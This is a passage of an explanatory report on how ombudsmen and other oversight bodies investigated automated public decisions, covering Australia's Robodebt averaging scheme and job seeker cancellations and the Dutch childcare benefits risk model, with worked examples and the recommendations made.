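# What Ombudsman Investigations of Automated Public Decisions Reveal About Explanation and Redress

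## What can an ombudsman do about an automated decision?

An ombudsman is an independent public official who investigates complaints about government and recommends how to put wrongs right. The service is free, so it is open to people who could not afford to go to court. More than 140 states have an ombudsman at national, regional or local level, according to the Venice Commission's *Principles on the Protection and Promotion of the Ombudsman Institution* (2019), the closest thing the office has to an international standard. (The Venice Commission advises the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, on constitutional matters.)

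Over the past decade or so, ombudsmen have investigated automated decisions, which are decisions about people that software makes, or largely fixes, with little or no human judgement. Agencies have used such software to raise debts against welfare recipients, take money from bank accounts, cancel unemployment payments and rank older people's need for care. An ombudsman can normally obtain the agency's internal documents, work out what happened, and declare in public that the agency acted unlawfully or unfairly, but normally cannot change the decision.

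### From complaint to investigation

Procedures differ between countries. Australia's federal office, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, is a good example because it has investigated several automated systems and its working methods are public. According to its *Complaints* page, the office generally declines a complaint if the person has not yet complained to the agency, or can still ask the agency or a tribunal to review the decision. Deadlines for those reviews keep running while the Ombudsman considers a complaint, and waiting for the Ombudsman is not grounds for an extension.

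The Commonwealth Ombudsman's staff assess every complaint but do not formally investigate them all. In the *Ombudsman Statement* (2026), the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, says they consider whether there is a sign of procedural failure, whether the problem is substantial or minor, and what the office could achieve by continuing. They then send some complaints back to the agency. For others, they make a preliminary inquiry, a short question to the agency that helps them decide whether to investigate. If they do investigate, they give the agency a preliminary view and invite its comments before reaching a final one.

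Ombudsmen handle most complaints quickly. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Parliamentary Complaint Handling Procedures* (2019), an internal manual, set a target of closing 70% of complaints within seven days and 90% within thirty. A week may be enough to get a missing payment looked at, but it is hardly enough to find out whether the software behind the payment follows the statute.

Ombudsmen can open an own-motion investigation without waiting for a complaint. It usually covers a whole programme and ends in a published report, after which the office monitors how the agency responds to the recommendations. Leads come from patterns in complaints, from community organisations and the press, and sometimes from the agency itself. For instance, the 2025 investigation into cancelled job seeker payments followed a warning from the head of the responsible department.

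This power matters more for automated decisions than for most others, because the people affected often do not know that software was involved. The Ombudsman of New South Wales (NSW), an Australian state, learned this from complaints about a state agency that had taken unpaid fines out of people's bank accounts. The complainants wanted their rent money back, and "they were not even aware of" the automation, according to the NSW Ombudsman's *The new machinery of government* (2021), a special report to the state parliament. The office found out about the software only during its inquiries.

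### What an ombudsman can find

The general name for the wrongs that ombudsmen look for is maladministration: conduct by a public body that is unlawful, unreasonable, unfair or otherwise wrong. Each ombudsman's statute fixes the exact list. Under section 15 of the Australian federal statute, in the text of AustLII's *Ombudsman Act 1976*, the Ombudsman may conclude that an agency's action

- appears to have been contrary to law, as when software stops a payment although the statute requires an official to consider the person's circumstances first;
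- was unreasonable, unjust, oppressive or improperly discriminatory, even if lawful;
- followed a rule or practice that is itself unreasonable, so that the software may have worked exactly as intended and the rule is the trouble;
- rested on a mistake of law or fact, such as a wrong income figure;
- was otherwise, in all the circumstances, wrong.

The Ombudsman can also criticise an agency for ignoring relevant considerations when it used a discretion, or for failing to give reasons.

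These grounds are broader than a court's, and automation widens the gap. Some rights to go to court depend on there being a "decision", and Australia's Federal Court has suggested that a decision generally requires a person to reach a conclusion by a mental process. A fully automated result might therefore not count. The NSW Ombudsman points out that an ombudsman avoids this problem because the office investigates conduct, which its statute defines as any action or inaction in administration. The agency is therefore accountable for what its automated system does. The office can also look beyond the individual result and examine the choice to automate, the data, the business rules, the testing, or what the agency told the public.

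An ombudsman needs documents to investigate an automated decision. The Venice Commission says an ombudsman should have a legally enforceable right to see all relevant documents and databases, including confidential ones, and to demand a reply from officials within a reasonable time. It does not call for the ombudsman's recommendations to be binding.

### Why ombudsmen recommend and do not order

The first ombudsmen, in Sweden and Finland, could prosecute officials. The Danish office could not, and most other countries copied the Danish model. Its supporters argue that persuasion works. In a transcript from Canada's Parliament on openparliament.ca, a speaker said of the Australian office, "The power is in the production of the report." Agencies had accepted 49 of the 51 major recommendations in the office's public reports of 2005–06.

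That rate is impressive, but it covers one office over one period, and accepting a recommendation is easier than carrying it out. Agencies may not act on suggestions that get less publicity. The NSW Ombudsman formally suggested that the fines agency, Revenue NSW, take expert legal advice on its software. Eleven months later the agency had not done so, and the Ombudsman commissioned the advice instead.

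A better argument for the advisory model is that an ombudsman can recommend many kinds of remedy, such as staff training, an apology, a plan for finding everyone affected by an error, or an amendment to the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the report on the job seeker cancellations, makes seven recommendations, including yearly training in administrative law for the staff who make such decisions and a plan to find and repair errors across the whole scheme. A judge deciding one person's case would rarely have reason to order such measures.

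### Where else a person can go

The ombudsman is seldom the first choice for someone who mainly wants a decision changed. Internal review, in which the agency reconsiders its own decision, is usually the quickest route, but the reviewer works for the body that wrote or bought the software. A tribunal is independent of the agency, considers the facts and law afresh, and can replace the agency's decision with its own. At the federal level in Australia, this is the Administrative Review Tribunal. A court mostly considers whether the agency acted lawfully, so a person can win there and still receive a new decision with the same result.

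Other bodies look at systems more than at individual cases. An auditor chooses which programmes to examine and assesses how well they run. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, from the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), describes a possible audit of an assessment system for which about 113,150 people were waiting in October 2025. A data protection authority oversees how personal information is handled. When New South Wales introduced roadside cameras to catch drivers using phones, the state's Privacy Commissioner advised on encryption and on keeping fewer images. That advice is useful but doesn't help a driver who disputes a fine.

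A royal commission is a temporary public inquiry that a government sets up into one serious matter, with powers to compel evidence. Australia held one into Robodebt, a scheme that raised unlawful welfare debts. Such a commission can investigate a matter more thoroughly than any standing body, but it dissolves once it has reported, so somebody else has to check whether anything changed. In 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the federal health department had not complied with two of the Robodebt commission's recommendations, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

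### Tax ombudsmen

Some countries have a separate complaint body for tax. Australians take complaints about the tax office to the Inspector-General of Taxation. In the United States, the National Taxpayer Advocate heads the Taxpayer Advocate Service inside the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, and has a power that most ombudsmen lack.

The power dates from 1988, when Congress wrote the post of Taxpayer Ombudsman into the tax code and allowed its holder to issue a Taxpayer Assistance Order if IRS enforcement was causing, or about to cause, a taxpayer "significant hardship". Congress later replaced the post with the present office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Taxpayer Advocate Service*, an order can require the IRS to take certain lawful actions, or refrain from them, by a set date. Under the statute, which the publisher Tax Notes reproduces, the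 IRS Commissioner or Deputy Commissioner can modify or cancel the order, but must give the Advocate written reasons.

The Advocate can act without an application from a taxpayer, much as an ombudsman can open an own-motion investigation, and reports each year directly to Congress without prior review by the IRS or the Treasury. During a government shutdown, however, automated IRS enforcement may continue while the employees who could relieve hardship are on furlough. LexBlog's *Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act Title IV Office of the Taxpayer Advocate* (2026) describes a bill that would close this gap.

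### Four jobs that software does

Government software does many things, but four jobs account for most of the disputes:

- Calculating an amount: Robodebt averaged people's income over time to work out how much welfare they had supposedly been overpaid.
- Selecting people for a check: the New South Wales cameras use software to pick out images that may show a driver holding a telephone, and an officer then reviews them.
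- Enforcing a debt or penalty: Revenue NSW used software to issue garnishee orders, which make a bank hand over a debtor's money.
- Classifying need: an Australian assessment tool sorts older people into funding levels for care.

The job an automated system does affects what a person needs to object. Someone can check an amount if they have the figures and the formula. Selection is harder to dispute, since the person may never learn why the agency chose them, or even that it did. By the time enforcement starts, the deadline for challenging the original debt may have passed. Classification often has no single right answer to compare the result with.

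### Rules, learned models and discretion

A rule-based system applies rules written by people, such as a benefit formula. One can in principle write those rules out as a chain of "if this, then that" statements. A learned model uses rules fitted to past data. Developers supply examples, and a training process adjusts numerical weights until the model's predictions match the examples well enough. The camera software is a learned model. Some learned models produce a risk score, a number that ranks people by their estimated likelihood of error or fraud.

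Most of the systems that ombudsmen have investigated were rule-based. Robodebt ran on an averaging formula, and ANAO describes the aged care tool as using a "rules-based algorithm". Revenue NSW's system combined rules with machine learning. Rule-based software can also be hard to understand. The NSW Ombudsman warns that some rule-based systems are so dense that no human could realistically grasp the whole process. The Commonwealth Ombudsman called the aged care tool a "technological black box", and the complaint was that public information did not adequately explain how the tool turned answers into results. Publishing the rules can do much to solve that problem, but it may not be enough for a learned model.

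The more serious legal difficulty concerns discretion, a legal power to choose between outcomes after weighing a person's circumstances. The word "may" in a statute often signals discretion, as does a test that calls for judgement, such as whether somebody is a "fit and proper person". Where the law requires a particular outcome if a fact is true, and that fact is plainly true or false, the NSW Ombudsman regards automation as largely unexceptional. Where the law leaves a choice, the office considers that an agency cannot fully automate the decision, because software that produces the same outcome every time in effect removes the choice. The job seeker case depended on this distinction, because Parliament changed a duty to cancel payments into a discretion in 2022 but the software went on cancelling them.

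The table sets out four Australian investigations. They cover calculation, enforcement and classification.

| Body | Year | System | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSW Ombudsman | 2021 | Revenue NSW garnishee orders | No formal finding; legal advice confirmed doubts about lawfulness |
| Robodebt Royal Commission | 2023 | Welfare debts from averaged income | Removing the human element was a key factor in the harm |
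| Commonwealth Ombudsman | 2025 | Job seeker payment cancellations | Contrary to law; 964 people affected |
| Commonwealth Ombudsman, as reported by EconoTimes | 2026 | Aged care assessment tool | Administered unreasonably; assessors could not replace results |

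## What did people need to know to dispute an automated debt?

In July 2016 the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid Australian welfare benefits through its Centrelink programme, launched the Online Compliance Intervention, which the press nicknamed Robodebt. By the end of that year DHS had sent debt notices under the scheme to 126,571 people. It later reduced or cancelled thousands of these debts when people supplied better records of their pay, but getting a debt changed was hard.

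### How the software arrived at a debt

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, while the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) usually holds only a total for the year. Robodebt used the yearly total to work out the fortnights. Glenn (2017), who investigated the scheme as Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, described the process in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*:

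1. DHS compared the earnings that a person had declared to Centrelink over a financial year with the pay that employers had reported to the ATO, and picked out cases where the two totals differed by more than a set amount.
2. The software sent a letter to the person's account on myGov, a government website, or to the last address on file. The person had 21 days to go online and "confirm" the ATO's figures.
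3. The person could enter their actual pay for each fortnight. If they did not reply, or simply accepted the ATO's total, the software spread that total evenly over the period for which the employer said they had worked. If they filled in only some fortnights, it spread the remaining income over the others.
4. The software recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and raised a debt for any overpayment. It often added a 10% recovery fee.

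Comparing yearly totals could flag people who had reported everything correctly. Someone who worked for half the year and claimed benefit for the other half did not have to tell Centrelink what they earned while off benefit, so the ATO's total would be higher than the one they had declared to Centrelink.

DHS had matched data like this for years, but its staff could investigate only about 20,000 of the roughly 300,000 discrepancies they found each year. It expected the new system to handle about 783,000 cases in 2016–17.

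### A worked example

Suppose a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and lives on benefits with no earnings for the other 13. The ATO's total for the year is A$26,000. The employer has wrongly reported that the job lasted all year, so the software divides the total by 26 and assumes the person earned A$1,000 every fortnight.

Suppose also, for simplicity, that the first A$150 of fortnightly income does not affect the benefit and that each dollar above that reduces it by 60 cents.

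| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Pay the software assumes | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Overpayment it calculates per fortnight | None, as the person received no benefit | 0.60 × (1,000 − 150) = A$510 |
| Total | A$0 | 13 × 510 = A$6,630 |

The software raises a debt of A$6,630, or A$7,293 with the recovery fee. The person actually owes nothing, because they earned nothing in the fortnights when they claimed benefit, and they told Centrelink so.

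Averaging gives the right answer if someone earns the same amount in every fortnight of the period. It can go wrong when pay varies or when the employer gets the dates wrong. In the example, if the dates had been correct, the software would have spread the A$26,000 over the 13 fortnights of work, and there would have been no debt. Even a careful employer could make this kind of mistake. Glenn describes a student who works for two weeks in each holiday, and whose employer reports a single job running from the first day to the last.

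Averaging could also work in a person's favour, for instance by hiding a fortnight in which they had earned a lot and declared too little. DHS could not say how often averaging helped or harmed people, because it had never modelled this.

### What people ran into

The Commonwealth Ombudsman received 331 complaints about these debts between November 2016 and March 2017, according to its *Answers to Written Questions on Notice* (2017). Glenn's investigation drew on complaints, DHS documents and meetings with welfare and legal groups.

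Until 20 January 2017, the first letter DHS sent people left out the telephone number of its compliance helpline, so they rang Centrelink's general lines and waited longer. The letter also did not tell them they could ask for more time or for an officer's help, and it did not clearly explain averaging. Glenn thought the word "confirm" might also have misled people into believing they only had to check the yearly total.

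This is roughly what happened to Mr S, a casual security guard whose income changed with his shifts. He said he had claimed benefit only when he was not working. He accepted the ATO's figure online because it was the correct total for the year, and the software calculated a debt of A$3,777.43. By his account, Centrelink then asked for payslips, which he no longer had, and refused to accept bank statements. His employer had gone out of business. In January 2017, after he asked for a reassessment and gave more details of his income, DHS reduced the debt to zero.

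Other people never saw the letter because they had moved since they last claimed benefits. Manthorpe (2019), the next Commonwealth Ombudsman, told a Senate inquiry in *Inquiry into Centrelink's compliance program* that many first heard about the discrepancy from a debt notice or a debt collector.

People who had kept good records could still get stuck in the online portal. Ms D had done casual work for three employers in 2014–15. She had payslips, a diary of her hours and her tax return, but she could not work out how to enter her fortnightly earnings, and she ended up with a debt of A$2,203.24. She suspected averaging and asked for a reassessment. She said that she got a text message at 2 am the next day telling her that the decision stood. After she took her payslips to a Centrelink office and asked for another review, a specialist cut the debt to A$332.21, but Ms D still did not understand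 why.

Many others had no payslips left. The scheme reached back to 2010–11, but the ATO asks people with simple tax affairs to keep their records for only two years. When the scheme began, DHS's own website had advised keeping employment records for six months. Glenn considered it unfair to expect people to find evidence from several years earlier.

Sometimes DHS already had the evidence a person needed. Ms H had left a job in November 2010, but the ATO data showed her working there for the whole financial year, and she received a debt notice for A$5,874.53. She could not get payslips from the business, which had since changed owners several times. Staff sent her back to the portal to provide bank statements she had already uploaded, and a debt collector demanded the full amount. Her Centrelink file showed that the agency had contacted the employer in December 2010 and confirmed the date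 she left. In January 2017 DHS reduced this debt to zero as well.

Staff in call centres and local offices often knew too little about the system to help. Many customer records had a note telling staff to refer the person to their online account. In a letter rejecting one man's claim for compensation, DHS conceded that its officers' failure to explain his debt "indicates a knowledge gap".

DHS planned to have staff help people it had identified as vulnerable. It identified them partly by flags that Centrelink used to manage job seekers' obligations, and Glenn warned that these could miss people. Someone might be able to look for work but not to use the portal, or might fall ill after they stopped receiving benefits. Disputing a debt could also be harmful. One woman without a flag wrote to the minister that she had lost her job because of the stress. DHS later cut her debt from A$4,386.09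 to A$507.55.

Glenn chose these cases to illustrate particular problems, so they are no guide to how far a typical debt was wrong.

### The facts that would have helped

In principle, a person could have disputed a Robodebt debt with four pieces of information. The table applies them to the worked example.

| What the person needed | In the worked example | What DHS provided in late 2016 |
|---|---|---|
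| The figures used | A$26,000 from one employer, for a job reported as lasting all year | The ATO's figures, attached to the first letter |
| The assumption of even earnings | A$1,000 in every fortnight | No clear explanation |
| The result for each fortnight | A$510 overpaid in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit | Details online, which some people could not find or follow |
| The evidence that would change it | Payslips, bank statements or a record already on file showing when the job ended | Inconsistent advice, including that bank statements would not do |

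Someone who has only the ATO's figures will probably check the total, find it correct and accept it, as Mr S did. They also need to know that the software assumes even earnings, because otherwise they have no reason to think that a correct total could produce a wrong debt. The fortnightly results make the mistake easy to see, because the person finds A$1,000 of income in a fortnight when they were out of work. They can then get the figure corrected if they know what evidence DHS will accept.

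### Who had to prove what

Better information would not have been enough, because DHS had also moved the burden of proof, which determines who loses when nobody can establish the facts.

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer first asked the person for payslips. If that failed, the officer generally wrote to the employer, using legal powers to demand payroll records. DHS allowed officers to average annual income only after they had tried "every possible means" of finding the real figures, and its internal guidance warned that averaging could produce incorrect debts.

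Meers, Durvasula and colleagues, who were on the Ombudsman's project team, write in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* that the scheme shifted almost all the work of collecting and entering old pay data to the person, and that the system used an average if the person did not supply the data in time. They considered DHS's decision to accept averages fundamental to the scheme's efficiency and scale, because officers no longer had to obtain payroll data.

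Under the new procedure, the person in the worked example could have all four pieces of information and still be unable to prove the debt wrong, if they had no payslips or bank statements and their former employer ignored their emails. Under the old procedure, an officer had to ask the employer before raising a debt, and the employer was legally obliged to answer. The officer would have learned when the job ended and raised no debt. The person would therefore have been better off under the old procedure, even if they had never heard of averaging.

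DHS had evidence before the launch that most people would not supply their own figures. In its 2015 pilot of 2,600 people, 40% got in touch after the first letter, and half of those went ahead with the ATO's data. So at most about one person in five supplied their own figures.

There is a reasonable case for putting some of the burden on recipients. They have a legal duty to report changes in their income, they know where they worked, and taxpayers have an interest in correct payments. Glenn thought it "entirely reasonable and appropriate" for DHS to ask people to explain a discrepancy. About 20% of those it contacted owed nothing once they had explained, about the same share as under the manual process. Glenn objected to critics calling this an error rate.

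The comparison offers limited reassurance, however, because the 20% includes only people who gave an explanation. Under the manual process, an officer would normally have contacted the employer of anyone who did not respond. Under Robodebt, the software raised a debt based on averaged income, which stood unless the person came forward later.

Meers and colleagues compare Robodebt with other government systems that rely on people to enter their own data, such as Centrelink's fortnightly income reporting and online tax returns. People using those systems report on recent periods and generally know to keep records. Under Robodebt, people were asked about pay from up to six years earlier, and many of them had long since stopped dealing with Centrelink.

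### What the Ombudsman recommended

Glenn made eight recommendations in April 2017. In summary, they asked DHS to:

1. reconsider recovery fees that the software had added automatically, for instance when someone got in touch about the debt;
2. put the helpline number on the first page of the letter, mention the possible debt earlier, and explain averaging and how to ask for more time;
3. explain in the portal that averaging might make a debt less accurate;
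4. obtain pay records from employers or banks if the person could not reasonably do so, and check Centrelink's own files;
5. fund the helpline properly, publish guidance, train staff and learn from complaints;
6. offer staff help to more people, including those with a homelessness flag;
7. telephone vulnerable people who did not reply, and consult organisations about the difficulties such people might face;
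8. evaluate the system and look for ways to avoid recovering too much before expanding it, and then expand it gradually.

Most of the recommendations concerned information and support. The one on pay records addressed the burden of proof, but only for people who had tried and failed to get the evidence, or who could not reasonably be expected to try. Everyone else still had to disprove the average. Glenn did not ask DHS to stop averaging. The government later accepted that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt, and the departments had misled the Ombudsman's office about the legal position.

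### What had changed by 2019

Manthorpe (2019) found in a follow-up report, also called *Centrelink’s Automated Debt Raising and Recovery System*, that DHS had carried out most of the recommendations. It had taken on about 1,500 extra staff, and callers to the helpline waited about 50 seconds. If someone had not replied, officers had to try to phone them at least twice before raising a debt. A new version of the portal explained averaging and warned people that they might have to pay back more than they owed.

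DHS had sent more than a million letters that still did not adequately explain how averaging could affect a debt. It had been testing different wordings since November 2017 and worried that technical detail would confuse or frighten people.

At the Ombudsman's suggestion, DHS drafted a flyer with an example in which "Susan" earns A$3,300 over three fortnights while on benefit. She must repay A$1,015 if DHS averages her income and A$995 if she supplies the real figures. Manthorpe thought that the flyer and a new paragraph in the letter would meet the recommendation. But a reader could easily conclude that finding old payslips would save only A$20, when payslips had cut Ms D's debt by almost A$1,900. An example about someone who had worked for only part of the year would have been a much better warning.

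An offer of review also achieved little when people did not know what they could dispute. DHS wrote to 114,653 people to say they could ask for a review, which would cover any recovery fee. Of these, 4,857 got in touch and 707 (about 0.6%) asked for a review. Some of the others may have owed the money, and some may never have received the letter. But DHS did not explain in the letter why it had charged the fee, or that personal circumstances might be a reason to remove it.

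Manthorpe therefore recommended that debt letters state the period of the debt, the income the person had reported and the income they had earned, the benefit they had received and the benefit they had been entitled to, and any recovery fee. In the worked example, a letter showing earnings of A$13,000 for six months when the person had no work would have exposed the mistake at once. For someone with irregular shifts, like Mr S, a list of income for each fortnight would have been more useful than totals.

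The burden of proof had hardly shifted. DHS now had guidelines for using its legal powers to obtain pay records, and Manthorpe counted that recommendation as met. But DHS had used the powers only about 570 times since April 2017. It raised 211,347 debts between May 2017 and August 2018, so it used the powers roughly once for every 370 debts, though the two periods differ slightly.

Manthorpe was particularly encouraged that the share of debts DHS later reduced or cancelled had fallen from about 16% before the 2017 report to about 8% after it. Some of this fall probably came from better selection of cases, since DHS had begun to filter out people who were unlikely to owe anything. However, DHS normally reduced a debt only after someone had disputed it, so the figure cannot be used to tell how many wrong debts people had paid without dispute.

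### What the 2021 report found

In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged ATO data alone, and in May 2020 it promised to refund those it had already raised. *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* (Manthorpe, 2021) examined how the agency, by then renamed Services Australia, was carrying out both commitments.

Services Australia identified 525,648 debts that rested wholly or partly on averaging, about 70% of all those raised under the programme. Its system did not record which debts relied on averaged data, so staff had to go through the files by hand, looking for signs such as long runs of identical fortnightly earnings. Some files did not contain enough information to determine how the debt had come about, so even the agency may not have had the explanation that some people needed.

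Meanwhile, Services Australia went on collecting each debt until staff had classified it, and some people kept paying for months. The agency said its software could not freeze only this type of debt. Manthorpe thought the agency should have been able to freeze all these debts at once and restart recovery only on those that turned out to be sound.

It also kept collecting debts where there was evidence that the person had "agreed" to the averaged income, until the government made these eligible for refunds too. Manthorpe doubted that such agreement meant much, because a person could accept that the ATO's figure was correct without realising that the software would spread it over many fortnights.

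Explanations were still poor. Services Australia put a short message on its website after the November 2019 announcement, but for six months it did not write to the people affected about what it was doing. One person who asked for details of a debt received copies of letters they already had.

The report also raised a problem with bank statements, which Glenn had wanted DHS to accept more consistently. They show pay after tax on the day it arrives, while the benefit rules generally use pay before tax in the fortnight when the person earned it, so DHS's software had to estimate the tax. Manthorpe recommended that, without other evidence, the agency use these estimates only if the person expressly confirmed that they matched their real fortnightly earnings.

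Even people who had appealed to a tribunal could be denied a refund. About 1,400 people had appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal over debts that relied on averaging. In August 2020 Services Australia was telling its staff that people whose appeals had not completely succeeded would get no refund, because it could not change a tribunal's decision. Manthorpe asked it to find a way to repay them, and it later told staff to refer such cases to a specialist team. His request was one of nine recommendations in the report, and Services Australia accepted seven of the nine, according to Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Releases Report on Services Australia’s Income Compliance Program*.

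## What can people do when a risk score selects them for investigation?

Someone whom software selects for a check can only answer the investigators' questions and object to whatever they decide, whereas someone with a Robodebt debt at least had an amount to dispute.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, often described as a case of a discriminatory algorithm, harmed parents through group fraud investigations, a risk model, and a rule that could cost a family a whole year's benefit over one unpaid bill. Parents needed different information to deal with each.

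### How 232 families lost their benefit

The Dutch state pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the final amount the following year. Toeslagen, a department of the tax administration, runs the scheme. In 2012 and 2013 it received reports of possible fraud involving childminders, and a team specialising in organised fraud recommended a closer look at one childminding agency. Inspectors visited 20 childminders in November 2013 and found that many had missing or doubtful timesheets. In May 2014 they examined the agency's books and had more questions.

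The inspectors had not established that any particular family was claiming wrongly, but on 9 July 2014 Toeslagen entered an end date of 1 September for all the parents who used the agency. The agency said there were 232 of them, which Toeslagen could neither confirm nor deny. These families were selected because they used the same agency, not because of a risk score.

The Nationale ombudsman's *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play", 2017) sets out the five letters that followed.

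| Date in 2014 | What Toeslagen wrote to the parents |
|---|---|
| 15 July | Their benefit for 2014 would stop, with no end date and no mention of the right to object |
| 21 July | They should bring evidence to a tax office |
| 21 August | Formal decision: they were entitled to benefit for January to August only. First mention of the right to object |
| 20 October | They were not entitled to benefit for any part of 2014 |
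| 21 November | Formal decision to the same effect |

Toeslagen then demanded back almost all of the families' benefit for January to August, and in many cases the benefit for 2012 or 2013 as well.

The statute required Toeslagen to ask for documents first, send a reminder if they did not arrive, suspend payments if it had a concrete reason for suspicion, and end the benefit only once it had established that the family was not entitled. Instead, Toeslagen ended the benefit first and skipped the reminder and the suspension.

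### Which document was missing?

Parents had to produce a record of the hours of childcare, the agency's invoices, and proof that they had paid every invoice in full. Many brought all of these documents to the tax office and left with a receipt. One official noted that a couple's papers looked correct and asked colleagues to telephone if anything was missing. Toeslagen ended the parents' benefit without giving any of them a second chance to supply documents.

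In October Toeslagen told parents they had not sufficiently proved that they had paid for all the hours, without naming the payments or the months. One mother asked repeatedly which documents were missing, and each time Toeslagen sent her the general list. Toeslagen later conceded that it should have given better reasons, but said parents could have worked out the gap from their own records, though with difficulty. This is a weak defence, because its officials had already found the gap and could have named it in a sentence.

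Staff could not help either, because a note on each file instructed them to promise nothing and to say only that the evidence was still under review.

An objection could restore parents' benefit only up to 1 September, so they had to apply again to receive it for the rest of the year. The system rejected applications with a start date of 1 September, the obvious choice, although Toeslagen said it would have accepted 2 September or later. Toeslagen deliberately did not tell parents this because it doubted their existing claims.

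The parents filed 390 objections. Toeslagen had 12 weeks to decide each one, or 18 with an extension. It missed the deadline in 160 cases (41%), by an average of eighteen months, and did not tell the parents about the delay. By late November 2016 it had decided 344 objections and upheld 51% of them. The decisions came too late for many families, who had already taken their children out of childcare or run up debts to the agency.

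### How one unpaid bill could cost a year's benefit

The investigation did so much damage partly because of how Toeslagen applied the payment rule. In principle, parents were entitled to the benefit only if they had paid all their childcare costs for the whole period of care or the whole year.

Suppose childcare costs €1,000 a month and the benefit covers €800 of it. A parent pays every invoice from January to August and receives €6,400. In September the benefit stops, and the parent cannot pay that month's invoice. Under Toeslagen's reading of the rule, the parent must repay the full €6,400. If the rule were applied proportionally, the parent would keep that money and receive nothing for September.

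Toeslagen had therefore helped cause the failure it later punished. A lawyer who represented about 45 of the parents said that officials handling objections asked for proof of payment for September to December, when her clients had no benefit to pay with.

In March 2017 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, ruled in one family's case that Toeslagen had ignored the rules on suspending payments. The family had paid all its costs up to the end of August, so it was entitled to benefit for those eight months.

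### What the ombudsman asked for and what the parents got

The ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, concluded that Toeslagen had in effect declared all 232 families guilty in July 2014. He made four recommendations:

1. follow the statutory procedure before suspending or ending a benefit;
2. state in each decision which information or evidence is missing or inadequate;
3. apologise to the parents who had suffered and offer them something for the distress;
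4. check rejected objections and pending appeals against the Council of State's ruling within three months, if the parents had supplied everything required.

The tax administration, the Belastingdienst, replied in November 2017 in *Uw rapport "Geen powerplay maar fair play"* (2017), accepting that it had leaned too far towards fighting fraud. It said that since July 2016 it had no longer ended benefits in the middle of an investigation, and that its decisions now specified what was missing. Its answer to the third recommendation was weaker. It would apologise, for instance, to parents who won an objection or appeal, and anyone who thought they had suffered a loss could submit a written claim. The government had also told the Tweede Kamer (2017), the lower house of parliament, that the approach suited the political climate of 2013 and 2014 and had inconvenienced "individual parents".

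The tax administration also pointed out that about half of the parents were still not entitled to benefit after reassessment, which gives its original suspicion some support. But it had stopped everyone's payments before it knew who was entitled, and by the time of the reassessment many entitled parents had gone two years or more without the money. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reported that the ombudsman again asked the government to find a solution for the families after a later Council of State ruling. A national compensation scheme came later.

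### How the model chose whom to check

Toeslagen also used a risk classification model from April 2013 to November 2019 to select individual applications for childcare and housing benefit. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the responsible minister to parliament, describes how the model worked.

It was a learned model, which staff trained on thousands of applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. If errors were more frequent when the childminder lived more than, say, 10 kilometres away, a longer distance raised the score. Paying only a small share of the childcare costs counted heavily. Other inputs for childcare benefit included:

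- the type of childcare;
- income and existing benefit debts;
- whether the applicant had a partner;
- the applicant's age and number of children;
- until October 2018, whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

Once a month, before payments went out, the model gave every new or changed application a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% scored below 0.2. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores, and the number they checked depended on how many staff were available.

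The officials saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection. One advantage was that they could not treat a high score as evidence against a family, but they also could not tell a parent why their application had been selected. They went through the whole application and asked for documents if they found a problem. New applicants could wait one to several months for their first payment. People who already received benefit kept it but had to wait for any increase.

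If a parent did not send the documents, or Toeslagen lost them, the official could wrongly reduce the benefit. The files that officials had checked then became new training examples for the model. Some applications may have been used as examples of incorrect ones only because a document had not reached Toeslagen. Toeslagen also checked some randomly chosen applications, which would have limited this effect but not removed it.

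The model was meant to prevent large debts by catching mistakes early. But according to the ministry, families often had to repay large sums after a check, because a small error could have serious consequences under the strict payment rule. After the model selected a family, this rule turned a missing receipt into a debt of thousands of euros.

### What the data protection authority found

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, began asking questions in 2017 after a tip-off and published its findings in July 2020 in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. In July 2017 the tax administration told the authority that it had no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of Toeslagen admitted that this reply had been incorrect or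 incomplete.

The authority demanded the model's scorecards, which listed each indicator and its points. They showed that not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's risk score from at least March 2016 until October 2018. Toeslagen said it had used the indicator since 2013, but the authority could not verify this because Toeslagen had not documented the model's earlier training.

Toeslagen had a legitimate reason to look at nationality, because foreign applicants must be living in the country lawfully to receive the benefit, but the indicator was a poor test of lawful residence. A French mother registered with a Dutch municipality could be entitled to the benefit, yet the model treated her the same as someone with no right to live in the country. An indicator that combined nationality with registration or a residence permit would have been more accurate and relied less on nationality.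 The authority therefore found the indicator unnecessary, unlawful and discriminatory. It did not find enough evidence of racial discrimination.

Dual nationality was not an input to the model, which counted a person with Dutch and Moroccan nationality as Dutch. The authority separately criticised Toeslagen for keeping records of Dutch people's second nationalities. It also found that investigators of group fraud had used nationality in a discriminatory way. In one case they requested data on all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality, although their own analysis found no link between nationality and misuse. The authority fined the tax administration €2.7 million in December 2021, according to DutchNews' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021).

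In 2013 the deputy ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator and, after hearing Toeslagen's explanation, concluded that the rules were not discriminatory by design but could have discriminatory effects. That was a sound judgement, but Toeslagen kept the indicator in its childcare benefit model for another five years. The ministry admitted in 2021 that nobody had properly examined the model's results as a whole until late 2019.

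### What ombudsmen now ask for

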